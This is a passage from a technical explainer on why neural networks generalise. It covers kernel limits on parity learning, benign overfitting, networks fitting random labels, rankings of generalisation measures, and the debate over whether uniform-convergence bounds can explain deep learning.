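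A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the n training inputs. Once the training inputs are fixed, its possible prediction functions span at most n dimensions, whatever the labels. There is one parity function for each of the C possible choices of k pixels, and these functions are mutually orthogonal. An n-dimensional space can capture at most a fraction n/C of their squared length on average. The squared error, averaged over the parities, is therefore at least 1 − n/C, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

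For parities of three out of 784 pixels, C, the number of possible parities, is about 80 million. A kernel method with 60,000 examples captures less than 0.1% of the average parity, and halving the squared error takes about 40 million examples. The proof applies to any kernel chosen before seeing the labels and, unlike the rotation argument, doesn't require symmetry. It doesn't directly limit how often the prediction has the wrong sign.

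A network that can change its features needs fewer examples. When k = 2 and a hidden ReLU unit starts with weights that are all ±1, the first gradient step changes each pixel's weight in proportion to the average of label times pixel, with examples that leave the unit inactive counted as zero. For one of the two relevant pixels, label times pixel equals the other relevant pixel, which affects whether the unit is active. The average is therefore about 0.4/√N. For an irrelevant pixel, it is about N times smaller.

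Random variation in the sample is about 0.7/√n, so on the order of N·log N examples are enough to distinguish the two relevant pixels from the rest. If training then discards the small weights, only four possible inputs remain to be learned. A kernel method needs at least on the order of N² examples. The difference is modest at N = 784, where halving the squared error takes roughly 100,000 examples with this procedure and 153,000 with a kernel method. At N = 10,000, the figures are 1.5 million and 25 million.

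Neither figure is the smallest number of examples that contains enough information to identify the target function. Suppose the label is the parity of ten out of 784 pixels. A wrong choice of pixels disagrees with the labels half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. By the union bound, 79 examples leave only the correct choice with probability at least 95%, but a search would have to check more than 10²² choices. With about 800 examples, a computer can find the answer quickly by solving linear equations modulo 2. Gradient descent on a fully connected network still fails with 60,000, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's bound showed. Solving the equations no longer works if even a few labels are wrong, although such errors only modestly increase the number of examples that a full search would need.

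### When memorising noise does no harm

Networks can fit wrong labels and still make nearly the fewest possible errors on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Two papers locate the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting for small convolutional networks. In their model, each image consists of two patches of D numbers each. One patch contains a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the correct label, ±1. The other contains Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry. The network applies its filters to both patches and adds up the results with fixed output weights.

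Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* that gradient descent only adds multiples of training patches to a filter. A trained filter is therefore its starting value plus multiples of μ and of each noise patch. All n images contribute to the μ term, but only one image contributes to each noise term.

For a rough calculation, suppose the learned part of a filter is proportional to nμ plus the sum of the n noise patches, each signed by its label.

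- On a new image, the signal contributes n‖μ‖². The memorised patches contribute n random terms of typical size σ²√D, which partly cancel to about σ²√(nD).
- On a training image, the filter also recognises the image's own noise patch, which contributes σ²D. If this exceeds n‖μ‖², the network can fit the image even when its label is wrong.

The memorised noise is thus strong on the image it came from and weak on all other images. The squared ratio of signal to noise on a new image is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴D).

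This ratio determines the result that Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for gradient descent when a small share p of the labels are flipped. Training drives the loss close to zero in either case. If the ratio is above a constant, the test error is at most

p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴D)),

and if it is below another constant, the error is at least p + 0.1. Since the test labels are noisy too, p is the best possible error. With 10% noise, the benign case approaches 10% if the theorem's limit on p allows that much noise, compared with the 18% that randomly drawn binary networks settle at under independent noise.

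The dimension D has two opposing effects. A large D keeps the noise patches nearly perpendicular to one another, so memorising one hardly affects the others, and the theorem requires D to be at least of order n². But the number of examples needed to learn the signal grows in proportion to D. For a given D, the sample size must therefore lie between about σ⁴D/‖μ‖⁴ and √D. With 60,000 images, each patch would need at least 3.6 billion numbers, while a whole MNIST image has 784. At that size, ignoring constants and logarithms, a signal of length 16σ is enough, even though the noise patch has length 60,000σ.

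An earlier theorem by Cao and colleagues covers data without flipped labels and networks whose activation is a ReLU raised to a power q above 2. Its threshold is n·(‖μ‖/(σ√D))^q, up to logarithms. The higher power speeds up whichever component grows first, so the early training steps determine whether the filters learn the signal or the noise. For q = 3, the theorem requires D to be at least of order n⁴ times the fourth power of the number of filters. The weights can move far from their starting values, so the result is outside the kernel regime.

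Memorised noise can even help when images of the same class have similar noise. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give each class its own pattern of correlations among the noise entries. Noise memorised from one unusual example can then help the network recognise others in that class, even if the main signal is too weak. Their error bound for such examples falls as the class gains training images and rises as other classes gain them. A larger majority class could therefore make unusual examples of a small class harder to classify, which would fit experiments in which discarding some of the majority's data reduced errors on the minority.

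## Testing whether a bound explains generalisation

A bound can be correct, and even tight, without explaining why a network does well on new images. The test-set bound is accurate to within about a percentage point, but the same calculation works for a nearest-neighbour rule or a coin toss, so it doesn't explain why one of them makes fewer mistakes than another. A VC bound is based on a possible explanation, the limited number of labellings that the architecture can produce, but its value for networks like A and B is far above 100%.

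### Five tests

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five requirements for a bound that explains generalisation. In a slightly broader form, they are:

1. Its value is below the error rate of guessing.
2. It falls as n grows, at about the same rate as the actual gap.
3. It ranks networks of different widths, depths and training settings in the order of their test errors.
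4. It is larger for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones.
5. It applies to the network that training returned, without compression or added noise.

They knew of no bound that met all their requirements. A bound can pass one test and fail others. The VC bound for network A falls as n grows and holds for whatever network training returns, but it is vacuous and takes the same value for true and random labels. Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.1% passes the first and fourth tests but fails the fifth. The spectral bound separated true from random labels in the AlexNet experiment, but its value for a network like A is millions of per cent.

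The second test needs care when labels are noisy. If noise makes 10% the lowest possible error rate, a network that fits every training label has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however large n is (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). A good bound must then also level off as n grows.

Bazinet and colleagues use a different checklist for their 2026 certificates. A bound should be computable and non-vacuous, and it should require no assumptions about the network and no extra data. Their method meets all but the last criterion. The checklist is sensible for somebody who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't cover whether the bound ranks networks correctly.

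### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. They kept the training settings the same. Without weight decay or data augmentation, every network fitted the true labels perfectly, and the other results were:

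| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

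Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels assigned to more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and did so faster than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart.

It is not surprising that suitable weights exist. Zhang and colleagues show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + N weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of N numbers each. The network projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and places one unit's threshold just before each point. Each unit can then correct the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this takes 120,784 weights, a quarter of A's total, though it needs 60,000 hidden units. The experiment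 also shows that ordinary SGD finds suitable weights without special tuning.

To see which explanations this rules out, take any bound on the gap that has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of 90 points, so a valid bound must nearly always be at least that large. With true labels, the gap is only 14 points, but the bound is still at least 90. This excludes:

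- the VC dimension of the whole class
- the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which is probably close to 1
- uniform stability, which does not depend on the labels, and with it Hardt and colleagues' bound for SGD.

The theorems behind these bounds remain true. They just cannot be the reason why the network with true labels does well.

The experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the labels, such as the norms and margins of the trained network, its compressed size, or its divergence from a PAC-Bayes prior. It also does not rule out stability measured on the actual data distribution, although the weakest form of stability is equivalent to the generalisation gap itself. A uniform bound could still work on a much smaller class, containing only the networks that training returns when the labels are true. The dispute about uniform convergence below concerns this last possibility.

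Explicit regularisation does not explain generalisation either. Switching off weight decay and data augmentation lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, switching off dropout as well lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. In one exception, weight decay stopped the small AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

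### Ranking thousands of networks

A measure can separate true from random labels and still rank ordinary networks badly. Zhang and colleagues give an example from kernel methods on MNIST. Applying a wavelet transform to the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of comparison on a large scale. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers, SVHN, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that a measure could not rank the networks correctly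 just by reflecting how well each had fitted the data. They then calculated more than 40 measures for each network and compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their actual generalisation gaps.

The basic score is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A second score, which averages comparisons in which only one setting changes, is needed because depth had a strong effect on the gap. A measure that recorded only the depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36 on the first and 0.11 on the second.

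| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path-norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| VC bound | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |

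For comparison, the true gap plus random noise of two percentage points scores 0.71 and 0.49. Sharpness measures how little the weights have to change, in the worst direction, before the training error exceeds 10%. It scores higher than the noisy true gap when one setting changes, but not over all pairs.

The spectral bound ranked only about 23% of pairs correctly, so the reverse ranking would have predicted fairly well. Depth explains much of this, because deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps but larger spectral bounds. The VC bound failed for the same reason. These results don't contradict the theorems, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls.

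Galanti and colleagues suggest that the loss function may have caused the negative correlations. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so once a network fits its labels, training can keep reducing the loss by enlarging the weights. This is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues stopped every network at nearly the same cross-entropy, which leaves less room for such growth. Rescaling the output also does not change a bound that divides by the margin. Jiang and colleagues found that more dropout usually reduced the gap while the norms grew, so dropout also contributed to the negative correlations. Training the same 2,187 networks with squared loss would show how much of the effect is due to cross-entropy. Galanti and colleagues used squared loss in their own experiments but varied far fewer settings.

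### Judging a measure by its worst failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) object to the averaging. They argue that if a theory is supposed to cover changes in depth, success with learning rates should not make up for failure with depth. They therefore score each measure by its worst result.

They varied learning rate, depth, width, n and the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). Each comparison was between two settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks with each setting, which gave 100 pairs, and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong network to have the larger gap. They left out comparisons where the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Over 1.6 million evaluations, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for all pairs, whereas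 random guessing would be wrong for about half.

This is a severe standard, and adding more comparisons can only make the worst result worse. The breakdown by setting is more useful:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more data. Some based on Frobenius norms rose with n, mostly for small networks, such as those with two layers and width 8.
- Most measures failed in most comparisons of depth. A few derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did better in some of them.
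- Width was hard to test at all. The networks were so large that widening them barely changed the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons stood out from the noise. Every measure failed almost completely in at least one of these.
- Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed.

The last result fits poorly with the earlier study, in which the spectral bound mostly ranked learning rates in the wrong order. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not. Rankings of measures evidently depend on which networks are trained, which is a reason to distrust a measure tested on only one architecture.

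A measure could rank every network correctly without being a cause of good generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the linear classifier that has the largest margin. We can bound its error using the length of its weight vector. Doubling the vector after training increases the bound but doesn't change any classifications. The data and the training rule determine the length, which predicts the error only if nothing else changes it.

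### Norms that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter found a more basic problem with norm-based bounds. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes. In each case they used SGD with one example per step, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As n grew, they observed that

- the test error fell like n^(−0.43)
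- the distance from the starting weights grew at least like n^0.4
- the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n
- the resulting spectral bounds grew at least like n^0.68.

With ten times the data, the test error would fall to about 37% of its former value, but the bounds would rise almost fivefold. They would rise because the norms in the numerator grow faster than the √n in the denominator.

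The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the effect depends on how the network is trained. Cross-entropy alone does not explain it, because the distance from the starting weights also grew when networks were trained with squared loss. Explicit regularisation may help, since the norm stopped growing in Galanti and colleagues' experiments with weight decay, described earlier. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their own results do not cover that case.

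### How uniform convergence can fail

The growing norms might only mean that norms are the wrong way to describe the networks that training finds. A better description could give a smaller class and a smaller bound. Nagarajan and Kolter rule this out in a specific case. They construct the smallest class that could work by discarding an unlikely fraction δ of the possible training samples and keeping only the functions that training returns on the rest. They then show that uniform convergence fails even for this class.

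Their simplest example is a linear classifier.

1. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is a vector of length 2/√n, which points one way for positive examples and the opposite way for negative ones. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers whose squares add up to about 32.
2. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step per example. The final weights are the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of ±1.
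3. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the output in the correct direction. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/D). If D is a thousand times n, that is about 1, and the classifier errs on roughly four inputs in 100,000.
4. On a training input, the classifier also recognises that input's own noise, which adds about 32. The output is therefore about 36 in the correct direction.
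5. Now reverse the noise part of every training input and leave the signals and labels alone. The recognised noise contributes −32 instead of +32, so the output is about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong.

Reversing Gaussian noise does not change its distribution, so a reversed sample is as likely as the original. If δ is at most 1/4, we can discard any set of samples with total probability at most δ, and the rest will still include some sample together with its reversal. The classifier trained on the first has a true error near zero but misclassifies every point in the second. A uniform bound must be at least as large as that difference, so it is close to 100%, even though every function in the class is a good classifier.

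A norm-based bound does no better. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so the margin bound from the earlier section gives roughly 190% for every n. Most of the weight vector's length comes from memorised noise, which hardly affects predictions on new inputs. The same mechanism produced benign overfitting in the convolutional networks of the previous section.

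To guarantee a low true error, we only need to know that the training error isn't far below it. This condition allows the error on the reversed sample to be far above the true error, as it is in the example, so the objection doesn't apply to a one-sided bound. Such a bound would hold trivially for this class because all the true errors are tiny, but using that fact would assume what we want to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques bound both directions, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated in one direction, are also nearly vacuous here.

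They then tested whether ordinary training produces the same effect. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network has to tell the spheres apart. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n points, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To build the bad sample, they moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and switched its label. This sample again has the same distribution as the original, and the network misclassified all of it. They observed this failure but did not prove it, because nobody has a formula for the trained weights of this network. They did prove that it occurs for an infinitely wide network with exponential activation functions.

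Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD on large networks generally finds a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points. The distortions occupy too little of the input space to affect the test error, yet a uniform bound has to allow for them.

These examples do not contradict the theorem that learning a class for every distribution requires uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, the theorem is about guarantees that hold for all distributions, while the examples each involve one algorithm on one distribution.

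### Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do much of the work if we apply it to a different predictor. They choose a surrogate that behaves much like the trained network but depends less closely on the training sample. On average,

gap of the network = (true error of the network − true error of the surrogate) + gap of the surrogate + (training error of the surrogate − training error of the network).

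Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. In the linear example above, one surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has few parameters, so its gap is easy to bound, and it makes no training errors. The remaining term is the extra true error caused by the noise weights, which is about four in 100,000. This can be calculated from the Gaussian distribution without uniform convergence.

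Negrea and colleagues construct their own artificial example, in which inputs are strings of N random bits and the correct label depends on whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier errs only on the opposites of the n training inputs, formed by flipping every bit. These make up at most n of the 2^N possible inputs, but the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as a sample as the original training set, so uniform convergence fails as before.

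For the surrogate, they forget the first k bits of each training input and average the classifier over all ways of redrawing them. The average true error stays the same, but the probability of an error on the opposite of a given training input falls to about 2^(−k), because the redrawn bits rarely match the original ones. With N = 784, n = 60,000 and k = 30, their theorem bounds the expected gap by 0.26%, so forgetting 30 of the 784 bits is enough to make the argument work. Forgetting all of them would be useless, because the formula would only restate the gap.

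They also analyse linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the surrogate is the solution training would have found if the labels had no noise. Alexander Tsigler found an error in this part, and the corrected version needs a stronger assumption about the data. The error does not affect the bit-string example.

Both sides accept the failure in the original examples but disagree about how much it matters. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered removing the noise weights, and objected that a bound for the modified classifier does not fully explain why the original one does well. The surrogate argument answers this objection only if we can also bound the difference between the two predictors. This is easy in these examples because we know the data distribution and have a formula for the classifier, but we have neither for a network trained on photographs. Bazinet and colleagues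 instead measure the disagreement on unlabelled images, which gives a valid number but does not explain why the two networks agree.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Michael Gastpar and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023). They call a bound uniformly tight if it stays close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Norm and margin bounds use only the training sample and the trained network. No bound limited to these inputs can be uniformly tight when the function class is too rich for the sample to determine the right function.

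Network A, which can shatter a set of 235,200 points, illustrates why. If these points are the only possible inputs and are all equally likely, about 77% of them will not appear in a sample of 60,000 examples.

- Coin tosses decide the labels of all the points. Training returns a network that fits the sample and labels the other points at random. It is wrong on half of those, so its true error is about 39%.
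- Somebody picks one of A's labellings at random, and it happens to be the correct one. The learning algorithm always returns that labelling, whatever the sample. Its true error is zero.

In both situations, the bound has the same kind of input, a random labelling and a sample that agrees with it. Nothing in the sample or the weights shows which situation produced them. A valid bound must nearly always be at least 39% in the first situation, so it is at least 39 points too high in the second.

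The second algorithm is absurd, but good learning methods also favour the right kind of function before seeing the data, though less strongly. A bound that ignores the algorithm and the source of the data cannot account for this preference. Testing on new labelled images would immediately distinguish the two situations.

Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that may depend on the algorithm, as stability bounds do. They find that if an algorithm is accurate on certain collections of distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. They stress that people may interpret these results differently. The theorems do not exclude a bound that is tight for ordinary SGD on natural images, but such a bound must rest on an assumption about the images, which its author should be able to state.

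### Is a preference for simple functions enough?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that the necessary assumption is already familiar. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, who quote and criticise the argument, Wilson reproduces the behaviour of large networks with only a flexible class of functions, a loss that penalises a poor fit to the data, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

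The supporting theorem is the compression bound described earlier, which depends on the length of a function's description instead of its number of parameters. Recording 60,000 random yes-or-no labels takes about 60,000 bits, but the bound guarantees 5% error only for descriptions of up to about 4,400 bits. It therefore correctly gives no such guarantee for a network that has memorised the random labels.

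There is evidence for this view. Lotfi and colleagues used this theory to derive a compression bound of 11.6% on MNIST, and experiments with randomly drawn binary networks suggest that, even without gradient descent, architectures are biased towards functions that generalise.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that calling this preference "simplicity" makes it look better founded than it is. The classical theorems concern the size of a class, so a class of a thousand very complicated functions has the same guarantee as a class of a thousand simple ones. For a single function, the length of the description depends on the language. Before seeing the data, we could choose a code that gives any one function a one-bit name, and the bound would be just as valid. The bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in the code we chose. Lotfi and colleagues attribute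 such short descriptions to the large amount of structure in real datasets, but, as Sterkenburg and colleagues say, this is an assumption about the learning problem and does not follow from the bound.

The objection is correct about the theorem, but it weakens the theorem as an explanation more than as a guarantee. Once somebody has fixed a code and found a network that fits the images and has a short description in that code, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple. The theorem does not explain why such a network exists or why training finds one. The guarantee also fails the fifth test, because it covers only the compressed network.

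Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to justify the preference but endorse none of them. The world might be simple, though they doubt that such a broad claim explains much. People might collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. Or the assumption of simplicity might hold only in some fields.

A more direct approach is to look for the simple function inside the trained network. Bazinet and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Dziugaite and Roy that prunes a network to find a smaller "teacher" with a low error rate, then uses the teacher in a PAC-Bayes bound. Buzaglo and colleagues had to assume that such a teacher exists. The pruning method's bounds can be computed, but so far it works only for networks with gated activation functions and residual connections.
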